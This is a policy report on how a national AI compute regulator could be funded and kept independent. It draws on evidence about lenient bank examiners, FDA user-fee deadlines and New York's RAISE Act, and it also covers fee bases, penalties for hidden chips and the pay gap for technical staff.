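Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. They made 62 percent of downgrades, and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of upgrades, which partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was widest for management ratings, where examiners have the most room for judgment. During periods of federal supervision, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans, but their lending grew at the same rate.

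States whose examiners were most lenient relative to federal examiners had higher rates of bank failure. At individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between federal and state ratings was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood of later getting into severe difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these links need not be causal, and that some bank failures are an acceptable consequence of lending that involves risk.

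The study is less clear about whether the fees caused the leniency. State departments charge banks fees to fund supervision, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations. This is consistent with the idea that payment leads to leniency, but state and federal examiners differ in many other ways. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees that individual banks paid, so they used bank size as a proxy, since state fees rise with a bank's assets. Compared with federal examiners, state examiners were about 30 percent more lenient towards a bank one standard deviation larger. But a larger bank also employs more local people, is more complicated to examine, and can more easily afford to change its charter.

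The evidence for other causes of leniency is better. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one standard deviation, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half. State examiners seem to have been protecting the local economy. Fees explain this pattern poorly, although a state also loses fees when a bank closes. States that spent more of their budgets on training examiners were stricter, as were states whose examiners had more experience. The number of examiners per bank and the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made no clear difference.

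### Washington Mutual and its regulator

Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank supervised mainly by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Three years earlier, it had started replacing low-risk, fixed-rate home loans with high-risk mortgages that it could sell in bulk to Wall Street (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2010, *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*).

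According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), Washington Mutual paid the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) at least $30 million a year in fees between 2003 and 2008. That was 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, which implies a total of roughly $200 million to $250 million a year. The OTS oversaw about 765 thrifts in 2009, so the others paid an average of about $250,000 each, and the agency would have needed more than a hundred of them to replace Washington Mutual's fees.

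The OTS was deferential to Washington Mutual. Ronald Cathcart, the bank's chief risk officer from 2006 to 2008, had also worked at banks supervised by the OCC and by Canada's regulator. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the OTS was "much more light-handed than I was used to" and that it believed in self-regulation. The agency normally kept its own record of the problems its examiners found and how each bank responded, but for Washington Mutual it came to rely largely on the bank's record.

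According to the Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, the Senate investigation found that the OTS also resisted the FDIC's attempts to regulate Washington Mutual, and that it had long promoted the interests of the thrifts it regulated. The FDIC had an examiner working full-time on the bank, and could recommend enforcement and act alone if the OTS did not.

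Banks also fund the FDIC, but they cannot escape its mandatory insurance premiums by changing charter, and riskier banks pay more. The premiums go into a fund that covers losses on insured deposits when a bank fails. Agarwal and colleagues note that Washington Mutual's collapse would have emptied the fund if JPMorgan Chase had not bought the bank's assets. The FDIC therefore had little to gain from keeping Washington Mutual happy and a great deal to lose from its failure, while the OTS's incentives were nearly the reverse.

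Even so, the case does not prove that fees made the OTS lenient. The OCC, which Cathcart found stricter, also depended on fees from banks that could leave, although the OTS got more of its income from a single bank. A thrift's fees depended partly on its condition, so if weaker thrifts paid more, a downgrade could have raised the OTS's income, as long as the thrift stayed. The agency may simply have believed that the bank's managers knew their business, as many people did during the housing boom.

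Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, provides more direct evidence that companies moved to get softer supervision. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, as cited by Agarwal and colleagues, the lender left the OCC and the Federal Reserve for the OTS in 2007 because the OCC was looking harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskier types of mortgage. Being known as the easier supervisor was enough to win the OTS Countrywide's fees without bending any rule in exchange, just as an audit firm in Gujarat gained business by being known as lenient.

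### Drug fees that came with deadlines

Pharmaceutical companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and cannot choose another American agency. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees to fund more FDA reviewers, and in return the FDA would accept deadlines for its decisions.

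By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months of an application, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News (*Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To...*). Some of the decline may have had causes other than extra staff and the deadlines, and the figures cannot separate the effects of those two. Whatever the cause, a review that ends a year earlier is a large benefit to patients waiting for an effective drug.

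The deadlines may have reduced drug safety. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA approved many drugs right before a deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs whose reviews ran past it. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that safety might improve if approval depended less on deadlines and more on "stable growth in FDA resources".

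The FDA disputed the findings. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency released its own figures, which showed slightly more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but not enough to rule out chance. Janet Woodcock, then head of the agency's drug division, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them. They could point to notorious examples, including Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. But safety withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the result.

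A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), used data from a longer period and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. It also looked at the FDA's meetings with outside advisers and found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when staff settle the warnings on the label and decide how to manage a drug's known risks. A drug could therefore deserve approval but reach doctors with inadequate warnings.

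No one assigned the drugs to deadlines at random. Drugs with difficult safety questions may take longer to review, which pushes their approval close to the deadline, and they might have caused more problems whenever they were approved. Comparing them with drugs approved even later reduces this problem, since those reviews took longer still, but does not remove it. Carpenter and colleagues (2012) matched similar drugs but still attached the usual cautions for such studies to their conclusions, and they accept that deadlines might do more good than harm overall.

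The FDA studies found rushed decisions, but nothing in them suggests that the agency treated a company better because it paid more. A company owes its fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and a deadline can lead to a quick rejection as well as a quick approval. If the results are right, the fees affected safety through the deadlines attached to them.

These conditions influence the FDA because its fee funding is temporary. No law requires the agency to meet its targets, but Congress renewed the fee program in 1997, 2002 and 2007, and the next renewal is due in 2027. An agency that keeps missing its targets negotiates from a weak position. Carpenter and colleagues explain that this can distort decisions because everyone can see a missed deadline and a budget cut would follow quickly, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

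### What an unhappy payer can do

A fee gives a company more leverage if the company can respond to an unfavorable decision by withholding the fee or paying it to someone else. A factory in Gujarat could hire a different auditor the next year, and an American bank could change its charter and pay its fees to a different regulator. A drug company can do neither, but the industry can bargain over the fee program when it comes up for renewal. A reactor owner has even less leverage because the NRC does not keep the money.

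Suppose that a harsh rating would have made Washington Mutual 10 percentage points more likely to change its charter. The OTS's expected loss would then have been 10 percent of $30 million, or $3 million a year. The same rating would have cost the OTS nothing if the bank had no other supervisor to go to. The potential loss can influence the agency even if examiners never think about money, because managers who worry about income will promote people who get on well with large banks.

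A compulsory fee protects a regulator's independence better than one that a company can withdraw, even when both cover the same share of the budget. The share that industry pays is a weak guide to capture by itself, though it gets most of the attention in arguments on the subject. A regulator funded entirely by compulsory fees may have less reason to please any one company than one that gets 15 percent of its money from a bank that can leave.

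However, making fees compulsory does not remove the influence of an industry acting together. A company that can take its money elsewhere may get special treatment while its competitors face the normal rules, whereas an industry that bargains over the fee law may get faster or looser procedures for everyone, written into a public agreement. Such an agreement is easier to see and oppose than special treatment for one company. It may be a fair exchange if the companies are paying for a service that used to be poor, but it affects every decision the agency makes.

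### Could a company leave a compute regulator?

A national compute regulator would be more like the FDA than the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), because companies that own AI chips in the country would have to register with it and pay whatever fee the law set. Data centers are also difficult to move, since they depend on fixed buildings, power connections and cooling equipment.

The most obvious way for a company to leave its regulator would be to build its next data center abroad. A cloud company with sites in many countries can shift its growth between them, and its customers can often use the new site over the internet. This threat is slower and more expensive to carry out than changing a bank charter, and US export controls limit which countries can receive the most advanced chips. But it could still influence a government that wants the investment, because a large data center brings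 construction work and tax revenue worth far more than any registration fee. State bank examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and a compute regulator might likewise go easy on a company that was choosing where to build. Funding the regulator from taxes instead of fees would not remove that pressure.

A legislature could also give companies a choice of regulator by accident. Some states might go further than New York's law on frontier AI developers and set up offices that inspect data centers. If a federal regulator accepted state inspections in place of its own, companies would have a reason to build in states with lenient inspectors. In banking, when alternating federal and state examinations replaced a system in which both examiners supervised banks at the same time, ratings improved and banks reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not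 changed. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as softer supervision, because the stricter examiner now came half as often. To avoid a similar result, a federal compute regulator could treat state inspections as extra information and keep its own schedule of visits.

The Gujarat results apply most directly if the law lets chip owners hire private auditors to confirm their registry entries. The auditors would then depend on the companies they were checking, even if the regulator were independent. The regulator could copy the experiment by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and sending a second team to recount the chips at a random fifth of the sites. A recount should be easier to interpret than a repeat pollution test, because the number of chips in a building changes less from week to week than a factory's pollution does. The recount would have to be unannounced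 so that companies could not move chips in or out beforehand.

This is less certain to work for AI, for two reasons. First, the experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but few firms may be able to inspect a large AI cluster. If there were only three, and all of them wanted consulting work from the same cloud companies, random assignment would do little to make them independent. The regulator would have to forbid auditors from selling other services to companies they might inspect. Second, the researchers raised the money for the pool that paid auditors in Gujarat, so the experiment did not test a pool financed by the plants. Compulsory contributions should work as well, provided that no company can influence which auditor it gets or what the auditor earns.

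The drug studies are most relevant to decisions that a company is waiting for. Keeping a registry up to date involves few of these, but approving new data centers or tamper-resistant chips would involve many. A company with billions of dollars of chips in storage has good reason to want a quick decision, and the regulator should have enough staff to make one. But writing deadlines into a fee law that expires every few years is risky, especially when a handful of companies pay most of the fees and would all help negotiate its renewal. Staff might then approve a security feature before they finish testing it, to protect the agency's income. A legislature could instead make the fees permanent, so that missing a deadline doesn't threaten the regulator's budget, and require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it misses one.

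## How could a compute regulator charge chip and cloud companies?

No law yet appears to charge companies for owning AI chips. The closest precedents charge AI developers or large online platforms for the cost of overseeing them, and the newest is in New York.

### New York's bill for AI developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

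Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid "the required share". Under section 1428(4), the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, must charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. The charge applies wherever a company's data centers are if people in New York use its model, so a company could avoid it only by giving up its customers in the state.

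"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act does not specify in proportion to what. According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, the state budget sets aside $10.4 million for the computer systems and staff that the law requires. If the department recovered all of that from five companies in equal shares, each would pay $2.08 million. If it charged them in proportion to revenue, a group with $400 billion in annual revenue would pay forty times as much as a developer with $10 billion.

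By late November 2026 the department did not appear to have published a formula or sent a bill. The charging section is not yet in force, so a bill would be premature. The National Law Review tells companies that assessment payments "require attention" but gives no amount. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the first full-time employee of the office that will administer the law started only in September. It also reports that the Trump administration has announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which could put the whole scheme in doubt.

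The department has divided this kind of cost before. It has licensed virtual-currency companies since 2015, and in 2022 the legislature told it to charge them for their supervision in proportions its head considers "just and reasonable" (the law's words, quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie). Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023) describes the resulting formula. Every licensee pays an equal share of the baseline cost, plus a charge for staff time that depends on whether it is small, medium or large, with the tiers set at 5, 15 and 30 percent of supervisory hours.

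Cabral, Weed and Castaneda (2023) add in *NYDFS Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* that a company's tier depends partly on the number of New York transactions it reports. The hourly rate covers examiners' pay and benefits plus a multiplier for overheads, much like the NRC's. Under *Section 102.3* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, the department sends four quarterly bills based on its estimated budget and a fifth that adjusts for the actual cost. The RAISE office could copy this formula, but the act doesn't require it to.

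A second bill would bring New York much closer to regulating compute. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that two legislators introduced it at the end of October. The bill would let the RAISE office limit the computing power developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. It would also require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices.

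The bill would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including companies that have not released a product. If these companies also had to pay the assessment, a charge based on revenue would collect nothing from one that had spent billions and sold nothing, although it might need as much oversight as any other.

### Platform fees in Europe, and a division California dropped

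The European Union has charged technology companies for supervision since 2023. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission recovers its costs from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each provider's fee depends on its number of users, up to a limit of 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. A company that made a loss that year therefore pays nothing. Meta objected that profitable companies had to make up the difference.

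Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The court accepted that the Commission could charge a fee. But the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions addressed to each company, and the law required it to use a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the existing fees in place for up to 12 months after its judgment became final. The Commission called the fault procedural and said it would adopt the method again in a delegated act.

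TikTok also complained that the method counted a person twice if they used both a phone and a laptop. A chip fee would raise similar questions. The regulator would have to decide whether a package containing two processors counts as one chip or two, and whether to count chips that are sitting in warehouses or broken chips that may wait months for repair. If the law leaves these definitions to the regulator without making clear how it should adopt them, a company can challenge its bill even if it accepts that it owes a fee.

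Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, recovers the cost of its online safety work by charging companies on the basis of revenue. Fees apply to companies whose regulated services earn at least £250 million a year worldwide, unless less than £10 million of this comes from the UK. The first charging year is 2026–27. Ofcom oversees a very large number of websites and apps, so a few big companies pay for the supervision of many small ones. This would suit a chip registry too, because a university with 200 chips should have to declare them, but billing it would cost more than the fee would raise.

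California nearly created a closer precedent for AI. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large models, would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department and let it charge developers to cover its costs. Legislators removed the division that August after objections from industry, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. SB 53, which California passed a year later, relies on existing state bodies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no equivalent of the disclosure statement to which New York attaches its charge.

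### What American law allows

A US federal agency cannot make an industry pay for its own regulation without clear permission from Congress. In 1970 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began charging cable television companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the full cost of regulating them. It relied on the same 1952 law that lets the NRC charge service fees.

The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). It read the 1952 law as allowing an agency to charge a company for the value the company receives, for example from a license it requested. Charging the company for work that mainly protects the public would look like a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

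Most charges for a compute regulator's work would count as taxes rather than fees. A company that asks the regulator to approve a tamper-resistant chip benefits from the review, but a company that has to declare its chips to a registry gets very little in return. The regulator could therefore charge for the review under the 1952 law, but to fund the registry it would need either taxes or a new law authorizing an annual fee.

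Congress has fairly broad freedom to let a compute regulator charge chip and cloud companies. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld annual fees on pipeline operators and held that Congress may let an agency set the details of a charge even if the charge counts as a tax. The pipeline law let the Secretary of Transportation base fees on the length of a company's pipelines, the volume they carried, the company's revenue, or some combination. It capped total fees at 105 percent of the money Congress had appropriated for the work. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court also upheld charges on telecommunications companies under a law with no numerical limit, because the law gave the FCC enough guidance about what the money was for. Courts would probably uphold a compute law that named the payers, the permitted fee bases and a maximum.

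Exports are harder to charge for because section 4815 of title 50 of the US Code forbids any fee for considering an export license application. BIS therefore reviews chip companies' applications at taxpayers' expense, and a compute regulator that took over this work would have to do the same unless Congress changed the law. The ban covers applications and other requests under the export rules, so it probably would not prevent a separate law from charging for chips that stay in the United States.

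The Constitution also prohibits taxes on exports. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo, because cargo value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbor. A regulator that charged a percentage of an exported chip's price would face the same objection. A charge that matched the cost of inspecting the shipment would be more likely to be upheld.

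Both prohibitions came up in the dispute over Nvidia's chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there, in connection with export licenses. Critics called this an illegal license fee and an unconstitutional export tax, while supporters saw it as a voluntary bargain. In December, Trump announced a 25 percent share for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. In January 2026, he turned to a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. An import tariff falls outside the wording of both prohibitions, though a challenger could argue that it is in effect an export tax.

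Whether or not it is legal, this kind of charge is bad for a regulator's independence. On $10 billion of sales, the government would collect $2.5 billion, far more than any plausible compute regulator would cost. The rest of the government would know that officials who refused an export license on security grounds were also turning away that money.

### Six ways to divide the same bill

The fee base, the quantity on which a regulator calculates its fee, can matter more to a company than the size of the regulator's budget. The table divides a budget of $100 million among three invented companies. The cloud group has 1.5 million AI chips and $400 billion in revenue, the chip designer has 100,000 chips and $200 billion in revenue, and the specialist cloud company has 400,000 chips and $10 billion in revenue.

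| Fee base | Cloud group ($ million) | Chip designer ($ million) | Specialist cloud company ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | 75.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Chips sold to others | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Megawatts (2,400, 150 and 450) | 80.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Revenue | 65.6 | 32.8 | 1.6 |
| Flat charge | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Inspection hours (5,000, 1,000 and 4,000) | 50.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

The specialist company would owe $1.6 million on one basis and $40 million on another, so it would spend heavily on lobbying for a fee based on revenue. The chip designer would spend heavily to prevent a fee based on sales. If the law lets the regulator choose the basis, as New York's does, the companies will lobby the regulator.

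The obvious basis for a charge is the number of chips a company holds, because the registry already records it. The law would need to weight chips by performance, or a company with many old chips would pay more than one with fewer but far more powerful new ones. A charge on sales would be simpler to collect because few companies sell AI chips, but it would miss the chips that Google and Amazon design and use in their own data centers. The regulator's income would also fall sharply in a year of weak sales, even though it would have just as many chips to track.

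A charge based on electricity use could rely on a utility's measurements, but it would count power for ordinary web servers and cooling pumps as well as AI chips, and a company that generates its own power may control the meter. A charge based on revenue could use audited accounts, but most of a large technology group's revenue has little to do with AI chips, so the regulator would have to decide which part counts. A flat charge is the hardest to manipulate but the most unfair to small companies.

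Hourly inspection fees track the regulator's costs most closely, and a company that keeps poor records pays for the extra visits. They also give every company a reason to complain when inspectors take longer.

A seventh possibility is to base the fee on a company's spending, which RAISE Act 2.0 would use to decide which companies it covers. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, already defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include security and evaluation as well as training. A fee based on that definition would charge a company more for testing its models thoroughly, so the law would have to exclude security and evaluation.

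A mix of charges probably works best. A small flat charge could cover the registry's fixed costs, a charge on weighted chips could pay for routine inspection, and hourly fees could cover reviews that a company asks for. A company then couldn't cut its bill much by changing one number. The pipeline law permitted a combination, and New York's charge on virtual-currency companies uses one.

### A fee that rewards hiding chips

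A charge on declared chips gives companies a reason to declare fewer of them, which is a problem for a regulator whose main task is to know where the chips are. Suppose the annual fee is $10 a chip and a company saves $1 million a year by leaving 100,000 chips off its declaration. If the regulator has a 5 percent chance of finding the hidden chips, the company gains on average unless the penalty is more than $20 million, because 5 percent of $20 million is $1 million.

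In general, the penalty has to exceed the unpaid fee divided by the chance of detection. If that chance is 5 percent, the penalty must exceed 20 times the fee, or $200 for each hidden chip. If it is 25 percent, the threshold falls to four times the fee, or $4 million in this example. Better inspections reduce the penalty needed, which helps because courts and politicians are reluctant to impose very large fines for what a company will call a clerical error.

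The RAISE Act's penalties were not designed for this purpose and would be much too small for it. A company that fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement can be fined $1,000 a day, which would take almost 55 years to reach $20 million. For more serious failures, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster reports that the original version allowed $10 million and $30 million. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that RAISE Act 2.0 would allow up to $1 million a day for a first violation, which would reach $20 million in 20 days.

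Saving $1 million in fees would be a weak motive for a large company to hide 100,000 chips, which would be worth $3 billion if each cost $30,000. A company that hid them would more likely be evading export controls or a limit on training, and no fee design would remove those motives. A chip fee would more often affect borderline cases. Staff who are unsure whether to count chips in storage, or chips that a subsidiary has leased, would have a small financial reason to leave them out every time, so most of the registry's errors would be undercounts.

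The regulator can reduce under-reporting by getting figures from chip sellers, who know how many chips they have delivered and to whom. If the buyer pays the fee, the seller gains nothing by giving a low figure, unless the two have made a private arrangement. The regulator can also check the figures against electricity use, since 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw roughly 100 megawatts. The law could also presume that a company still holds every chip it has bought, and keep charging for each one until the company proves that it has sold, exported or destroyed it.

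Competitors might also help identify companies that under-declare. If the fee has to raise a fixed total, other companies must pay the $1 million that one company avoids, and they may know from suppliers and former employees that its declaration looks too low.

### When one company pays 30 percent

The number of payers also affects independence. Suppose five companies fund a regulator's $100 million budget, paying 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. If the largest payer leaves and the regulator's costs stay the same, the other four would have to pay $100 million instead of $70 million, and each company's bill would rise by 43 percent. The budget is realistic for a federal body, since StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) mentions a draft bill in Congress that would authorize $100 million a year for a federal AI standards center.

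| Company | Bill before ($ million) | Bill after the largest leaves ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 35.7 |
| C | 20 | 28.6 |
| D | 15 | 21.4 |
| E | 10 | 14.3 |

When one of the NRC's 95 operating reactors closes, the others' fees rise by about 1 percent. But companies decide whether to close reactors, and some own many of them. Constellation Energy, the largest operator, runs 21. If all of those closed, the annual operating fee for each of the remaining 74 would rise by 28 percent and exceed the legal cap. The nuclear industry is therefore much more concentrated than it looks from the number of reactors, though still less concentrated than the example with five invented companies.

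When a company leaves, the chips or reactors it paid fees on may stay in use. If Constellation went bankrupt, other companies would probably buy most of its reactors and take over the fees. Similarly, if company A sold its data centers to the other four, they would pay more in chip fees overall but no more per chip. The 43 percent rise applies when the chips leave the country or stop running, or when the fee depends on something that disappears with the company, such as its revenue.

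Even if no company leaves, concentrating fees on a few companies makes lobbying worthwhile. If the legislature cuts the regulator's budget by $10 million, company A saves $3 million a year. The owner of a single reactor would save only about $105,000 from an equal cut at the NRC, so it would usually leave the lobbying to a trade association, though Constellation, with 21 reactors, would save $2.2 million.

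Even $30 million is trivial for the largest companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, or about $46 million an hour, so a little over two hours of that spending would fund the regulator for a year. A fee would hardly affect whether they built another data center, and complaints that it would drive away investment deserve little sympathy. Saving money is also unlikely to be their main reason for opposing the regulator's budget, since they would gain more from keeping the regulator too small to inspect them often.

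Industry funding appeals to politicians because chip and cloud companies are wealthy enough to fund the regulator without a tax rise. The charge would be a much heavier burden on a specialist cloud company with thin profits, which might have to raise its prices while larger competitors absorbed the cost. If the law ignored this difference, the fee would protect the largest companies from competition, as Stigler would have predicted.

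### Protecting the budget

A legislature can reduce the paying companies' influence over the regulator by writing the fee formula into law. The law would state the fee base, each company's share and how the total grows, for example with inflation and the number of chips in the registry. A regulator with no discretion over a company's bill cannot offer a discount or be pressured into one. But chips change quickly, and a formula written around today's processors may make little sense in five years. The law could let an expert body revise only the formula's weights, on a fixed schedule and after publishing its reasons.

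Reserves help when a large payer leaves. In the invented example, a reserve of $30 million would let the regulator spread the 43 percent rise over three years. The four remaining companies would pay $80 million in the first year, $90 million in the second and the full $100 million in the third, and the reserve would cover the shortfalls of $20 million and $10 million. Building that reserve would take a surcharge of 6 percent for five years. Legislatures tend to spend other bodies' reserves, so the law would need to restrict the money to the regulator's own work. It would also need to cap the reserve, or the companies could fairly object that they were paying for nothing.

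Setting the budget for several years at a time makes it harder for companies to retaliate against the regulator. With annual budgets, a company that resents an inspection in March can ask legislators to cut the regulator's funding in the autumn. Under a five-year budget, it may have to wait until the dispute has been forgotten. To avoid renewal talks like the FDA's, the law could keep the existing formula in force until the legislature agrees on a new one.

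A body other than the regulator could also collect the money. In New York the same department will calculate the assessments, collect them and house the office that oversees the developers. If the tax authority collected them instead and paid the regulator a fixed amount on fixed dates, a company could not put pressure on inspectors by paying late. The government would bear any shortfall and pursue the debt. Separate collection would give less protection to a regulator that could lose a payer altogether, as the Office of Thrift Supervision could have lost Washington Mutual.

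Tax money makes the most sense for funding enforcement. Suppose the hypothetical regulator takes company A to court and the case costs $20 million. If the regulator adds the cost to the general bill, A pays $6 million towards its own prosecution, and its four competitors pay the other $14 million although they have done nothing wrong. All five would then want the regulator to settle quickly. Billing A for the whole cost would be worse if A had to pay even when found innocent. Refunding A after an acquittal would make the regulator afraid to bring difficult cases.

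New York has partly separated enforcement from the collection of filings and fees. StateScoop's November 18 report describes a new unit in the attorney general's office that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, while the Department of Financial Services receives the companies' filings and charges them for its costs. The unit can sue without putting the department's income at risk. But the legislature must still approve the attorney general's budget, and a case against a very large AI company could last for years. To protect such a case from a change of government, the legislature could set aside litigation money in advance and let the unit carry over what it does not spend.

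## How large is the pay gap for hardware and machine-learning experts, and what narrows it?

A regulator with a secure budget can still be unable to hire a chip engineer, because US law limits most federal employees' pay, while companies competing for the same people offer larger salaries and shares. The pay gap varies widely by skill, and for most of a compute regulator's work it is smaller than news about AI researchers' pay suggests.

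### The skills and the work

A compute regulator would need at least five kinds of expertise.

| Skill | What the regulator needs it for |
|---|---|
| Chip architecture | Deciding which products count as AI chips and how to weight them by performance |
| Firmware security | Testing whether the low-level software on a chip resists tampering and reports its location correctly |
| Data-center power and networking | Estimating how many chips a site could run, and whether two sites work as one |
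| Machine-learning workloads | Checking a company's account of what its chips are computing |
| Auditing of records | Matching registry entries with shipments, invoices and serial numbers |

Governments already employ many auditors, but few people who can judge machine-learning workloads. Suppose a developer with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips says six months of training cannot have exceeded the RAISE Act's threshold of 10^26 calculations. Each chip can perform about 10^15 calculations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. The cluster would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, so the claim looks true. At a lower precision, however, the same chips run about twice as fast and could reach it in about 145 days. The regulator needs staff who know to ask which precision the developer used and how to check the answer.

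### Salaries and shares

The General Schedule, the standard US federal pay scale, covers most professional staff. Experienced specialists are usually in its top three grades, which in Washington pay from about $122,000 to $197,200 in 2026. The upper figure is a legal cap, tied to a rate on the separate scale for senior political appointees. In the San Francisco area, where the local supplement is larger, most staff in the top grade have reached the cap, so a promotion or another year's experience does not raise their pay.

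The company figures below are approximate and come from job advertisements in 2025 and 2026. They show what companies offer recruits, which may be less than they pay to keep their best people.

| Employer | Salary for technical specialists | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government, Washington | $122,000–197,200 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–145,000 | None |
| EU AI Office, contract staff | Roughly €50,000–95,000 | None |
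| Nvidia, senior engineers | $184,000–356,500 | Yes, often a large part of total pay |
| Google, senior engineers | Roughly $170,000–300,000 | Yes, plus a bonus |
| AI laboratories, research engineers | Roughly $300,000 to over $500,000 | Yes, often worth more than the salary |

The British institute pays these amounts by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil-service salaries. At the top of the range, the allowance is about £76,000, which is more than the salary itself. The total is a little under $200,000, close to the American cap, although engineers generally earn much less in Britain than in the United States. The EU figures look worst, but EU staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, and many also receive an allowance for living abroad.

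Shares contribute the most to the pay gap. The Wall Street Journal calculated at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few very large awards raise that average, and shares in a private company are hard to sell and can lose their value. But even at half that average, the shares would be worth several times a federal salary. Recruits may also have to sell shares they own in the companies the regulator oversees, which salary comparisons don't capture.

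### The price of a 50-person team

The table below prices a technical team with ten people for each skill. The amounts are assumptions, informed by the ranges above.

| Ten people in each group | Government salaries ($ million) | Market salaries ($ million) | Market bonuses and shares ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip architecture | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Firmware security | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Power and networking | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
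| Machine learning | 1.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Auditing | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 8.6 | 12.9 | 13.0 |

The government would pay the 50 staff $8.6 million a year and industry would pay them $25.9 million, a gap of $17.3 million. The ten machine-learning experts account for $10.2 million of that gap, mostly in shares and bonuses. Shares and bonuses also make up most of the gap for the other 40 people. Matching their market salaries would cost only $2.1 million more, which the regulator could do if the law let it pay each person up to $260,000. The machine-learning experts would still each earn $140,000 less in salary than in industry and give up about $800,000 a year in shares and bonuses.

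These figures leave out the federal pension and job security, which some engineers value highly. They also reflect a boom, and a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices would narrow the gap more than any pay law Congress is likely to pass.

### What the existing agencies have

The US export-control bureau, BIS, is the largest of the bodies doing related work. GAO found that its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but that it had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted bureau-wide planning in 2016. Most of the bureau's senior leaders then took forced "early retirement" in the first two months of the Trump administration, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025).

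The administration has since tried to expand the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions. Congress provided $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The bureau then asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027.

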